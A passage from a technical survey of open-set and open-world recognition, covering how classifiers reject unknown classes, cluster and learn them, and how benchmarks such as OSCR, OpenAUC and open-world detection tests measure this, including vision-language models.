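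Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested the system on streams of 5,000 images. Half came from 1,000 known ImageNet classes and half from 5, 10, 25 or 50 unknown ones. The score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the system labels known images more correctly and groups rejected unknown ones more accurately. The strict and loose checks differ in how many validation groups served as examples of good groups.

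| Unknown classes | No learning | No check | Strict check | Loose check | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.506 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.424 | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.580 |
| 50 | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.525 |

With the better check in each row, learning without labels gave between half and two thirds of the improvement that true labels did. The result still depended on some labels, because Jafarzadeh and colleagues trained the check on validation groups whose true classes they knew.

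Waiting for rejected images to form large groups worked less well than learning from them immediately when there were many unknown classes. With five unknown classes, the best system that waited scored 0.594 on average and the best immediate one 0.552. With 50 unknown classes, the immediate version led by 0.486 to 0.442. Each of those 50 classes had only 50 images in the whole stream, so waiting for 20 of them to form a group probably used up too much of the stream.

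The test was also easier than the worked example, because half of the images were unknown. If the system rejected 80% of the unknown images and 5% of the known ones, 94% of the images it rejected would be unknown, compared with 47% in the worked example.

### Complete systems since 2025

Recent systems combine rejection, grouping and learning, but their published results do not always test the three together.

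In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang, Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process on satellite and aerial images. The classifier first learned 94 classes from labelled images. It then received unlabelled images that mixed known classes with 95 new ones, rejected the apparent unknowns, clustered them and learned the clusters as new classes. Accuracy fell from 91.3% after the first stage to between 28.9% and 51.3% after the second, depending on how the system detected unknowns and limited forgetting. The best result came from using the maximum logit to detect unknowns and iCaRL to limit forgetting.

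Xiang and colleagues attribute the fall to noise in the new classes. Detection was weak, with an accuracy of only 55% to 64% on unknown images. But the second test also covered twice as many classes, and the model may have forgotten some old ones. The experiment has no matching run with true labels, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. The description also omits how the researchers set the number of clusters, which matters because k-means, its example of a clustering method, requires that number.

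The OpenCML system of Parmar and Thakur works on text, such as customers' questions to a bank. It groups rejected texts with BIRCH, an algorithm that stores each group as a count, a sum and a sum of squares. If three texts have the values 1, 2 and 3 on one feature, BIRCH stores 3, 6 and 14, and can calculate the group's mean and spread from these numbers without keeping the texts. The system then names each group with a keyword taken from its texts. This naming method was 74% to 98% accurate across four datasets.

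Accuracy fell steeply over the four rounds of learning, which the averages reported earlier do not show. On the banking questions, it fell from 89.6% with 14 classes to 42.5% with 20 when the system stored 250 old examples, and to 54.7% when it stored 1,500. The best final result on any dataset was 71.3%, with nine classes. The paper does not make clear whether these rounds used the discovered groups or the datasets' true labels, so the figures may not include clustering errors. Its clustering results also contain a mistake. The paper defines the V-measure as the harmonic mean of two other scores, so it must lie between them, but the paper gives 0.53 for scores of 0.77 and 0.64.

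*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* describes a system that classifies radio signals from 18 known types of drone and also receives signals from six unknown types. It rejects a signal if its distance from the nearest class mean is more than three standard deviations above that class's average distance. It then clusters the rejected signals with k-means and with a Gaussian mixture model, trying different numbers of groups.

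The system uses two rules to choose the number of groups. The first picks the point after which adding groups does little to reduce the spread within them. The second picks the number with the highest score, a weighted sum of four measures of cluster quality. The system uses the first rule's number if its score is at least 90% of the highest, and otherwise uses the second's. In the test, one of the four measures, the Calinski-Harabasz index, contributed 0.42 of the winning score of 0.77. This index grows with the number of signals, so the same weights could produce a different number of groups in a larger pool.

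The chosen clusters had a purity of 92%, meaning that 92% of signals belonged to the most common drone type in their cluster. Purity does not penalise splitting one type across many clusters, so it would be 100% if every signal had its own cluster. The system also discards low-purity clusters before learning, and calculating purity requires the true types, which would not be available in use.

After the update, accuracy was about 98% on the new classes. On the old classes, it was 0% without stored examples and 100% with five per class. Replaying a few stored examples therefore prevented forgetting in this test, but the results come from a single division into known and unknown types.

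### Why clustering cannot settle the classes

Some clusters count as errors only because the dataset defines its classes differently. Jafarzadeh and colleagues found that their system had learned one class of tree trunks and another of treetops. Both groups were visually consistent, but they lowered the system's score because the dataset classified trees by genus or species. In the drone test, one drone type dominated two clusters, probably because its signals differ when it hovers, records or navigates. A security service that wants to know what a drone is doing might find those two clusters more useful than the official type.

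The same photographs of dogs could form one class for a self-driving car and dozens for a vet. The car might even need only one class for dogs, raccoons and foxes. The images alone can't determine which grouping is correct, because they contain evidence for all of them.

The labelled classes used in category discovery give some guidance on how finely to divide the new ones. In the example with six animals, suppose that the dogs at 0 and 2 have different breed labels. Three groups now match only 75% of the labelled animals, while four match all of them, so the estimate of k rises from 3 to 4 even though the animals' positions are unchanged. This works only if the new classes should be as finely divided as the old ones. A vet's classifier may have 50 classes for dog breeds but need only one for raccoons.

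A person therefore has to choose the level of detail, but does not have to label every image. If clustering divides the pool of 170 photographs into ten consistent groups, the person only has to name the ten groups. Starting with too many groups is safer than starting with too few, because a person can merge two groups by giving them the same name, but has to go back to the individual photographs to separate a mixed group.

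## How should a system that rejects unknowns and adds classes be tested?

A good test measures whether a system names known classes correctly, rejects unknown ones, and keeps doing both as it learns new classes. Most tests cover only part of this, and their results depend heavily on which classes the researchers treat as unknown.

### Why counting classes is not enough

The usual test has a fixed list of classes, some known and the rest unknown. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure called openness to describe how far such a test departs from closed-set classification. If the system knows K classes and the test contains T classes in total, then

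openness = 1 − √(2K / (K + T))

Openness is 0 when every test class is known, and it approaches 1 as the number of unknown classes grows. With 6 known classes out of 10, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13%. With 20 out of 200, it is 57%.

The table lists the openness of five standard tests and the AUROC that Vaze and colleagues obtained on each with the maximum logit and improved training.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC (%) |
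|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13% | 99.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% | 97.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 83.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% | 96.5 |

CIFAR+50 has the highest openness but is easier than CIFAR10. In the CIFAR+ tests, the known classes might be aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, while the unknown ones include bees and porcupines. In the CIFAR10 test, cats may be known and dogs unknown. Openness depends only on the number of classes, so it doesn't reflect how similar the known and unknown classes are, or how many images each class contributes.

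Vaze and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with 1,000 known classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points. Replacing 1,000 easy unknown classes with 1,000 hard ones left openness at 18% but lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points.

### Unknown classes of graded difficulty

The easy and hard classes come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built to control how closely unknown classes resemble known ones. It has four parts:

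| Part | Known classes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
| Bird species | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Car models | 98 | 76 | none | 22 |
| Aircraft models | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues used the tree that organises its categories, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree between them. For each candidate class, they added up its distances to all 1,000 known classes. They used candidates with low totals as hard unknowns and those with high totals as easy ones.

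Adding up the distances can hide a close match. Suppose the known classes are dogs, cars, trucks and buses. A raccoon might be 4 steps from dogs and 12 from each vehicle, for a total of 40. A chair might be 14 steps from dogs and 8 from each vehicle, for a total of 38. The chair then counts as the harder unknown, although a classifier is much more likely to confuse the raccoon with a dog.

The bird test relies on visible features instead. Each image is labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and Vaze and colleagues averaged these labels to describe each species. An unknown species counts as hard if its description closely matches that of a known one.

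All the classes in this part are bird species, so what counts as a new class is also clear. In the CIFAR+ tests, a classifier might separate vehicles from animals by background or texture, without learning what makes something a new kind of object.

### A perfect AUROC with wrong labels

As noted earlier, AUROC ignores whether known inputs get the right labels. The following invented results show how misleading this can be.

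| Input | Label from A | Score from A | Label from B | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog | 0.90 | dog | 0.90 |
| Bird | frog | 0.80 | bird | 0.80 |
| Frog | dog | 0.70 | frog | 0.35 |
| Raccoon (unknown) | dog | 0.40 | dog | 0.40 |
| Owl (unknown) | bird | 0.30 | bird | 0.30 |

Classifier A has a perfect AUROC of 1 because all three known animals score higher than both unknown ones, but it labels the bird a frog and the frog a dog. Classifier B labels all the known animals correctly, but its AUROC is 0.83 because the frog scores lower than the raccoon.

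The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, also takes the labels into account. It plots two rates against each other for every possible threshold θ:

- the correct classification rate, CCR(θ), is the share of known inputs that have the right label and a score of at least θ
- the false positive rate, FPR(θ), is the share of unknown inputs with a score of at least θ

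At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers have an FPR of 0, but A has a CCR of 1/3 and B has a CCR of 2/3. At a threshold of 0.35, both accept the raccoon, so each has an FPR of 1/2. The CCR stays at 1/3 for A and rises to 1 for B. When the threshold is low enough to accept everything, the CCR equals ordinary closed-set accuracy.

OpenAUC condenses this into a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input has the right label and also scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. With N_K known and N_U unknown inputs,

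OpenAUC = (1 / (N_K × N_U)) × (number of pairs in which the known input has the right label and the higher score)

For A, only the two pairs that include the dog count, so OpenAUC is 2/6, or 0.33. For B it is 5/6, or 0.83. OpenAUC cannot exceed closed-set accuracy. If no scores are tied, it equals the area under the OSCR curve, because that area is the average CCR when each unknown input's score is used in turn as the threshold.

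The choice of measure can change which method comes out ahead. On the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Vaze and colleagues obtained these results, in percent:

| Method | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | Area under OSCR, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL | 78.2 | 79.3 / 74.0 | 66.3 / 63.0 |
| Maximum logit | 78.8 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 67.0 / 63.4 |

ARPL separates known from unknown images slightly better, but the maximum logit does slightly better once the labels count too.

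Bisgin and colleagues object to reducing the OSCR curve to its area. Half of the area comes from thresholds that accept more than half of the unknown inputs, which would be acceptable in few applications. A developer also can't use the area to choose a threshold. Some methods cannot reach a low FPR at any threshold, so the left end of their curve is missing. Bisgin and colleagues add that many papers report a single OSCR figure without explaining how it was calculated.

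They prefer to report the CCR at fixed FPRs, such as 1% and 10%. When they need one number to choose a method's settings, they add up the CCRs at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting 0 for any FPR the method cannot reach.

The source of the images to be rejected matters as well. As described earlier, background training helps most when the images to be rejected come from the background classes used in training. In the test with dog breeds, the CCRs for the softmax score at an FPR of 1% were, in percent:

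| Training | Rejecting background classes | Rejecting unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 31.9 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 60.5 | 40.8 |

With ordinary training, the background classes were the harder group to reject because they resembled dogs more closely. Training on background images made them the easier group. A test that used only background classes would therefore greatly overstate how well the system rejects unknown classes.

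### Tests in which the list of classes grows

The ImageNet test that Bendale and Boult used for NNO was the first protocol for open-world recognition. The system may learn 500 of the 1,000 classes, in stages, while the other 500 stay unknown. At each stage, the researchers test it on the classes learned so far, first alone and then together with a fixed number of unknown classes. They repeat the process with other divisions of the classes.

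Bendale and Boult define the open-world error as the sum of two rates:

error = (share of known images with a wrong answer) + (share of unknown images accepted)

Rejecting a known image counts as a wrong answer. Each rate has its own denominator, so the error does not depend on how many of the test images are unknown. The error can reach 2, so it is not a percentage.

| System | Error on known images | Unknown images accepted | Open-world error |
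|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names every known image correctly but never rejects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "unknown" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gets everything wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A useful system should therefore score well below 1. Bendale and Boult plotted overall accuracy instead, which makes this comparison hard to see. The earlier estimate for NNO with 500 known and 500 unknown classes corresponds to an error of about 1.67, which is worse than always answering "unknown".

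The stages of the test are also not equally open, as the experiment with 100 unknown classes shows.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 29% |
| 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 150 | 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 100 | 11% |

The same effect made NNO's closed-set and open-world accuracies seem to converge. Keeping openness at 29% would require 400 unknown classes at the last stage, but the added classes might be easier or harder than the first 100. A simpler test keeps the same unknown classes throughout and reports the two error rates separately, so that any rise in the share of unknown images accepted comes from the system.

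The protocol also tests rejection and learning separately, using different classes for each. Some later tests, including the one for RARL, use the classes to be learned next as the unknowns, which is closer to real use.

### Tests for object detectors

An object detector has to find each object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name it. In open-world object detection, it must also find objects of unknown classes, mark them as unknown and later learn their names. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, credit Joseph and colleagues with coining the term in 2021.

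The standard test has four tasks, each adding 20 classes. After the first task, the detector knows 20 classes and the other 60 are unknown. It knows 40 after the second task and 60 after the third. After the fourth, no unknown classes remain, so researchers measure only how well the detector finds known objects.

They measure this with mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision summarises how many of the detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects, and mAP is the average over all classes. Three other measures deal with unknown objects:

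- Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown.
- Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that the detector gives a known label.
- Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce precision, the share of the detector's known-class boxes that are correct. It equals P_K / P_(K∪U) − 1, where P_K is the precision without unknown objects and P_(K∪U) is the precision with them.

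Suppose a test contains 40 unknown objects. The detector marks 10 as unknown, gives 12 a known label and misses 18. Its unknown recall is 10/40, or 25%, and its absolute open-set error is 12. For the known objects, it produces 80 correct and 20 incorrect boxes. Its precision is 80/100 without the unknown objects and 80/112 with them, so wilderness impact is 0.80/0.714 − 1, or 0.12.

None of these measures is enough by itself. Testing the same detector on twice as many similar photographs would double the absolute open-set error. The other 18 objects affect neither that error nor wilderness impact, so a detector can do well on both by overlooking unknown objects. Unknown recall counts missed objects, but a detector can raise it by marking many random regions as unknown.

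Measuring precision for unknown objects would expose these false finds, but it would require labels for every object in every photograph. The photographs come largely from MS-COCO, which has labels for only 80 classes. *REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector found a curtain and a ladder that other methods missed. Neither is among the 80 classes, so these finds don't raise unknown recall, and a precision measure would count them as mistakes.

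Missing labels affect training too. During the first task, a photograph of a horse next to a zebra has a label only for the horse. Ordinary training treats everything without a label as background, so it teaches the detector to ignore zebras, which it should later mark as unknown.

Researchers commonly divide the 80 classes in one of two ways. In M-OWODB, the first task uses the 20 classes of an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, which include horses and cars. Zebras and trucks are among the unknown classes, so the detector has already learned to find objects similar to some of the unknowns. S-OWODB avoids much of this overlap by keeping all the classes in a broad group, such as animals or vehicles, in the same task.

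The scores that Zhang and colleagues report only partly support their description of S-OWODB as more challenging. The table compares their detector with ORE, Joseph and colleagues' original detector, and ORTH, the strongest earlier method on most measures. All figures are percentages, and mAP covers all the classes learned so far.

| Detector | Benchmark | Unknown recall, tasks 1 / 2 / 3 | mAP, tasks 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
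|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | M-OWODB | 4.9 / 2.9 / 3.9 | 56.0 / 39.4 / 29.7 / 25.3 |
| ORTH | M-OWODB | 24.6 / 26.3 / 29.1 | 61.3 / 47.0 / 41.3 / 37.9 |
| REAL-OW | M-OWODB | 25.5 / 26.9 / 29.6 | 62.6 / 49.0 / 42.2 / 38.7 |
| ORE | S-OWODB | 1.5 / 3.9 / 3.6 | 61.4 / 40.6 / 33.7 / 31.8 |
| ORTH | S-OWODB | 24.6 / 27.9 / 31.9 | 71.6 / 51.3 / 48.8 / 46.2 |
| REAL-OW | S-OWODB | 24.9 / 29.8 / 33.3 | 76.9 / 56.9 / 50.5 / 47.1 |

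ORE's unknown recall is lower on S-OWODB after the first task, but the newer detectors do about as well there and better in later tasks. Their mAP is also higher throughout.

Even the best of these detectors finds only a quarter to a third of the labelled unknown objects. Part of the difficulty is the detection task itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained a similar detector with labels for the unknown objects, its unknown recall on M-OWODB was still only 32.9% after the first task and 40.5% after the second. They left out detectors that use large vision-language models, so the table doesn't show the best any system can do.

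The rise in unknown recall from task to task doesn't prove the detectors improve either, because the set of unknown classes changes each time. A combined mAP also hides differences between old and new classes. After the fourth task on M-OWODB, REAL-OW had an mAP of 42.8% on the 60 older classes and 26.7% on the 20 newest. The drop in its mAP on the original 20 classes, from 62.6% to 59.4% after the second task, directly measures forgetting.

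### Which errors matter, and how common are unknowns?

The proportion of unknown inputs can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose system A labels 80% of known inputs correctly and rejects 40% of unknown ones, while system B labels 60% correctly and rejects 80%. If 10% of inputs are unknown, A is right 76% of the time and B 62%. If half are unknown, A is right 60% of the time and B 70%. The two systems are equally accurate when a third of the inputs are unknown.

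It also matters how harmful each kind of error is. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) separates false acceptance of an unknown input, false rejection of a known input, and misidentification, in which a known input gets the wrong known label. Its method, MPRisk, ranks an existing system's decisions by risk so that people can check the most doubtful ones first.

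MPRisk starts with the probability of each known class and of "unknown". If the system accepted the input, the risk of false acceptance is the probability of "unknown", and the risk of misidentification is the total probability of the other known classes. If the system rejected the input, the risk of false rejection is the total probability of all known classes. Another term flags rejections that may be due to poor input quality, such as a blurred photograph. The final score is a weighted sum of these terms.

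For example, suppose the system accepts a photograph as a dog, with probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.1 for "frog" and 0.3 for "unknown". The risk of false acceptance is 0.3, and the risk of misidentification is 0.1. The system rejects a second photograph, with a false-rejection risk of 0.45. With equal weights and no quality problem, the second photograph is riskier, with a score of 0.45 compared with 0.4 for the first. If a false acceptance counts three times as much as the other errors, the first photograph's score rises to 1.0, and a person should check it first.

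Erlygin and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well a score ranks decisions. The ratio is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for a random one. On a face recognition benchmark, with a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown faces, MPRisk reached 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with weights tuned on validation data. Many small false-rejection risks dominated the version with equal weights.

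The best method can depend on the threshold. For a speaker recognition benchmark, the table compares the highest softmax probability with a score based on recording quality.

| Unknown speakers accepted | Recording quality | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.88 |

Tuned MPRisk was best or tied for best at all 12 thresholds tested on four image and audio benchmarks. It also did well on most of the five text benchmarks, but an earlier method, HolUE, did better on questions from Yahoo Answers. Nearly all the errors on those questions were false rejections, which HolUE was particularly good at finding.

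These probabilities depend on how common the developer expects unknown inputs to be. Suppose the features of a photograph are three times as likely for a known class as for an unknown one. If half of all inputs are unknown, the probability that this one is unknown is 25%. It falls to 3.6% if a tenth are unknown and rises to 75% if nine tenths are. Erlygin and colleagues assumed that half of inputs were unknown on all nine benchmarks and report that earlier work found the method robust to this choice. The probabilities can still be wrong even if the rankings are robust, so a developer who wants to interpret them needs a realistic estimate of how common unknown inputs are.

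### What else can distort the results?

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the details of a medical test set-up can matter. It uses recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) from 206 people with epilepsy, with the seizures divided into 11,296 windows of 15 seconds each. Four seizure types with at least 12 people each are the known classes, and four rarer types are unknown. In each of four rounds, the researchers also left one of the common types out of training and treated it as unknown.

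In a comparison of seven detection scores on a pretrained network, the best average AUROC for the rare types was 0.66, and the differences between the leading scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For the common types left out of training, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.58 with every score, only slightly better than guessing. When the threshold accepted 10% of the rare-type windows, only 26% of the known windows were labelled correctly, even with the best score.

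#### Thresholds chosen with the test unknowns

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues set each threshold to reject 5% of the known windows from a separate group of people, without using any unknown seizures. Some other researchers choose a threshold that works well on the unknown inputs in the test, which makes the result look better than it would be in use. For example, if known images score 0.6 or more and the test unknowns score 0.5 or less, a threshold of 0.55 makes no errors in the test, but the next unknown class might score 0.7 and be accepted as known.

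AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but researchers can still tune other settings on the test unknowns. Zhang and colleagues tried different ratios of two training phases and chose the ratio with the highest unknown recall after the second task. If they chose it using the same test images as in their main results, those results are slightly too favourable. Vaze and colleagues limited their main comparison to methods that used no outside images for training or for choosing a model.

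#### The choice and order of classes

In the seizure test, the AUROC for the rare types reached 0.78 in the round that left out one common type, but was between 0.48 and 0.55 in the round that left out another. A test with only one of these divisions could therefore have made the detector look fairly good or useless. Closed-set accuracy also ranged from 43% to 86% across the rounds and repeated runs.

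With more classes, the differences tend to average out, which may be why Bendale and Boult's results varied so little between divisions of ImageNet.

A growing system is also sensitive to the order in which it learns classes. Features learned from vehicles may suit animals added later less well than features learned from a mixture of both. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, which varied the training. But the benchmarks fix which classes belong to each task, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

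#### New classes that also come from new sources

The people with rare seizure types never appear in the training data, so a detector might reject a recording because the person is unfamiliar, even if it cannot recognise a new seizure type. The same would happen in an animal test if someone had taken all the raccoon photographs at night and all the dog photographs by day.

To check this, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues compared windows of the left-out types from people absent from training with windows from people whose other seizures were in the training data. For one type, a standard score had an AUROC of 0.60 for new people and 0.51 for familiar ones, so it may have been detecting new people rather than the new type. For another type, the AUROC was 0.53 in both groups. The rare types can't be tested this way because everyone who has them was absent from training.

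#### Classes seen during pretraining

A class may be missing from a classifier's training data but present in the data used to pretrain its network. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, Vaze and colleagues pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet without its labels. This keeps the names of future classes out of pretraining, though the images may still have included many of the objects.

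Bakhtiarvand and colleagues found that 30 of the 206 people in their study also appeared in the unlabelled recordings used for pretraining. Only one of the 30 had a rare seizure type, and the pretraining data contained none of that person's seizure recordings. Such a precise check is rarely possible for networks pretrained on billions of web images.

### What recent work tests together

*Open Horizons* tests rejection and the learning of new classes in separate experiments with different networks. The rejection test used CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes. CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text, performed best. Its AUROC was between 84.5% and 88.0%, depending on the scoring method, compared with 48.1% to 64.6% for an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet. Even with its best setting, CLIP rejected 37.6% of known images at the threshold that rejected 95% of unknown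 ones.

The learning test used the ordinary network instead of CLIP. It started with seven CIFAR-10 classes and added the other three one at a time, with 1, 5 or 10 images of each. The best method reached 84.7% accuracy with 10 images per new class. The two results can't be combined, because no experiment measured how well CLIP learns new classes from so few images, or how well it rejects unknown images after learning new classes.

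The table compares this with the other recent tests.

| Work | Tests rejection | Adds classes | Tests rejection again afterwards | Learns from the inputs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Horizons* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bakhtiarvand and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Zhang and colleagues measure both how well a detector rejects unknowns and how well it learns new classes after each task, but the dataset supplies labels for the new classes whether or not the detector found those objects. A detector that missed every zebra would still get the same labelled zebras in the next task. OpenHAIV learns from the images it rejected, but its test doesn't include a matching run that uses true labels.

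A complete test would run the same stream of inputs twice. In one run, people would label only the inputs the system rejected. In the other, the system would get correctly labelled examples of every new class. The difference in final accuracy would show how much poor rejection slows or distorts learning.

### What a report of results should contain

At a minimum, researchers should report:

- the known classes, known negatives and unknown classes, how they chose them, and how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones
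- the data used for pretraining, with any overlap they could find
- how they set the threshold and other settings, and on which data
- the share of known inputs with a correct label, with a wrong label and rejected, separately for old and new classes
- the share of unknown inputs accepted at each stage, using the same unknown classes throughout
- the correct classification rate at several fixed false positive rates
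- the variation over several class divisions and, for a growing system, several orders
- the results of a well-trained network with a simple score, such as the maximum logit, on the same test
- the number of labels that people supplied, and whether the new classes came from rejected inputs

The main error rates fit in a small table. This invented example shows a system that starts with 50 classes and adds 10.

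| Stage | Images | Correct label | Wrong known label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes | Known classes | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| 50 classes | Unknown classes | none possible | 20% | 80% |
| 60 classes | Original 50 classes | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 60 classes | 10 new classes | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 60 classes | Unknown classes | none possible | 26% | 74% |

A reader can use these rates to calculate results for other conditions. If each class has the same number of images, the system labels 70.7% of known images correctly at the second stage. Its open-world error therefore rises from 0.42 to 0.55. If a tenth of the inputs the system receives in use are unknown, its overall accuracy at the second stage will be 71%.

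## Do large pretrained models remove the problem of unknown classes?

A vision-language model learns from a large collection of images paired with text, so few everyday objects are completely new to it. It can still label a raccoon "dog" with near certainty if "raccoon" is missing from the list of labels written for the task, because it chooses only from that list. Broad pretraining makes new classes easier to add, but it does not remove the need to reject unknown ones.

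### Classifying with a written list

A model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, the developer writes a list of labels. The model converts each label into a vector, compares it with the photograph's vector, and returns the most similar label. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.

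Suppose the list contains "dog", "bird" and "frog", and the photograph shows a raccoon. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before applying a softmax, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability.

| Label | Similarity to the photograph | Probability with three labels | Probability after adding "raccoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.24 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Bird | 0.18 | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
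| Frog | 0.17 | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Raccoon | 0.31 | not on the list | 99.9% |

The model could recognise the raccoon, but "raccoon" was not on the list of class names it was given. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) therefore redefine the problem for these models in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They treat the classes on the list as the known classes, whatever the pretraining data contained. Because the list is finite, the classifier is closed-set.

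A category can be missing in three different places, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Where the category is missing | Example | Does adding its name to the list help? |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining data | A drone that went on sale last week | Probably not, because the model has never linked the name to an image |
| The label list | A raccoon, when the list is "dog, bird, frog" | Yes |
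| The user's task | A raccoon sent to a service that identifies dog breeds | Only if the system then treats "raccoon" as a reason to reject |

### Removing the right label and adding nonsense words

Miller and colleagues tested six vision-language classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 labels and then without the correct one. In the second run, every remaining label is wrong, so the model should reject the image. The test is hard because removing one dog breed, for example, leaves many similar breeds on the list.

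With the full list, the models labelled 62% to 79% of the images correctly. Miller and colleagues then looked for thresholds to separate these correct answers from the wrong ones in the second run. When a threshold kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of all the answers it accepted were right. These percentages depend on the large number of unknown images in the test, but the figures imply that even with the best score for each model, this threshold accepted 53% to 69% of the images whose label was missing.

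The highest softmax probability worked better than the highest cosine similarity for detecting unknown classes, with AUROCs of 79.7% and 72.2% for CLIP. CLIP's logits are its cosine similarities multiplied by a constant, so this is the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues found for ordinary networks, where the maximum logit usually beat softmax. A developer therefore can't assume that the best score for an ordinary network will also suit a vision-language model.

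One possible remedy is to add labels meant to match unknown images. Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl", as well as random vectors that correspond to no text. If the raccoon photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "braxl" and a lower similarity to "dog", the system rejects it. But the system also rejects a blurred photograph of a dog if its similarity is 0.25 to "braxl" and only 0.24 to "dog".

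The table shows this trade-off. Before the additions, each model gave a wrong label to 100% of the images in the second run.

| Model | Added to the list | Images given a wrong label when the right one is missing | Accuracy with the full list, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 70% | 62.1% / 57.3% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 46% | 76.8% / 68.4% |
| LanguageBind | 2,500 random words | 42% | 78.5% / 69.1% |
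| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 52% | 75.7% / 69.0% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 5% | 75.7% / 21.1% |

The random words also improved ImageBind's ranking of the remaining answers. At the threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 53% to 66% for ImageBind, but only from 46% to 50% for CLIP. In some models, the random words mostly caught images whose scores were already low enough for a threshold to reject.

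Miller and colleagues also tried adding real words to the list, using class names that were related, but not too closely, to the ImageNet classes. Both accuracy and the detection of unknown images got worse. A list of every noun in the dictionary would leave few objects without a name, but each extra name is another possible wrong answer.

Object detectors that use written labels had similar trouble. On photographs from MS-COCO, seven detectors produced about 20 to 300 wrong boxes per image when the correct labels were missing. Adding 100 random vectors to one of them, Detic, eliminated all the wrong boxes but cut correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

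### Models that answer in their own words

A multimodal large language model takes images and text as input and answers in free text, so it doesn't need a list of classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared free naming with a choice among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, using corrected annotations for 625 of the classes. GPT-4o was right for 77.6% of images when it named them freely and 81.3% when it had the list. Qwen3-VL did better with free naming, scoring 76.7% compared with 71.4% when it had the list.

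These scores are little help in judging how the models handle unknown classes, because Kisel and colleagues convert every free answer to the closest ImageNet label. For one photograph, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. The conversion replaces such an answer with a known class, even when the original name was right. Kisel and colleagues also count any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that have no correct ImageNet label.

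Models given the full list were instructed to choose from it, but they sometimes gave another answer. The table shows how often.

| Model | Images with one undisputed label | Images with no correct label |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 23.6% | 42.5% |

All four models answered outside the list more often when no listed label was correct, but they still chose a listed label for most of those images. The instructions allowed only listed labels, so these results measure the models' default behavior rather than their ability to reject an image when asked to.

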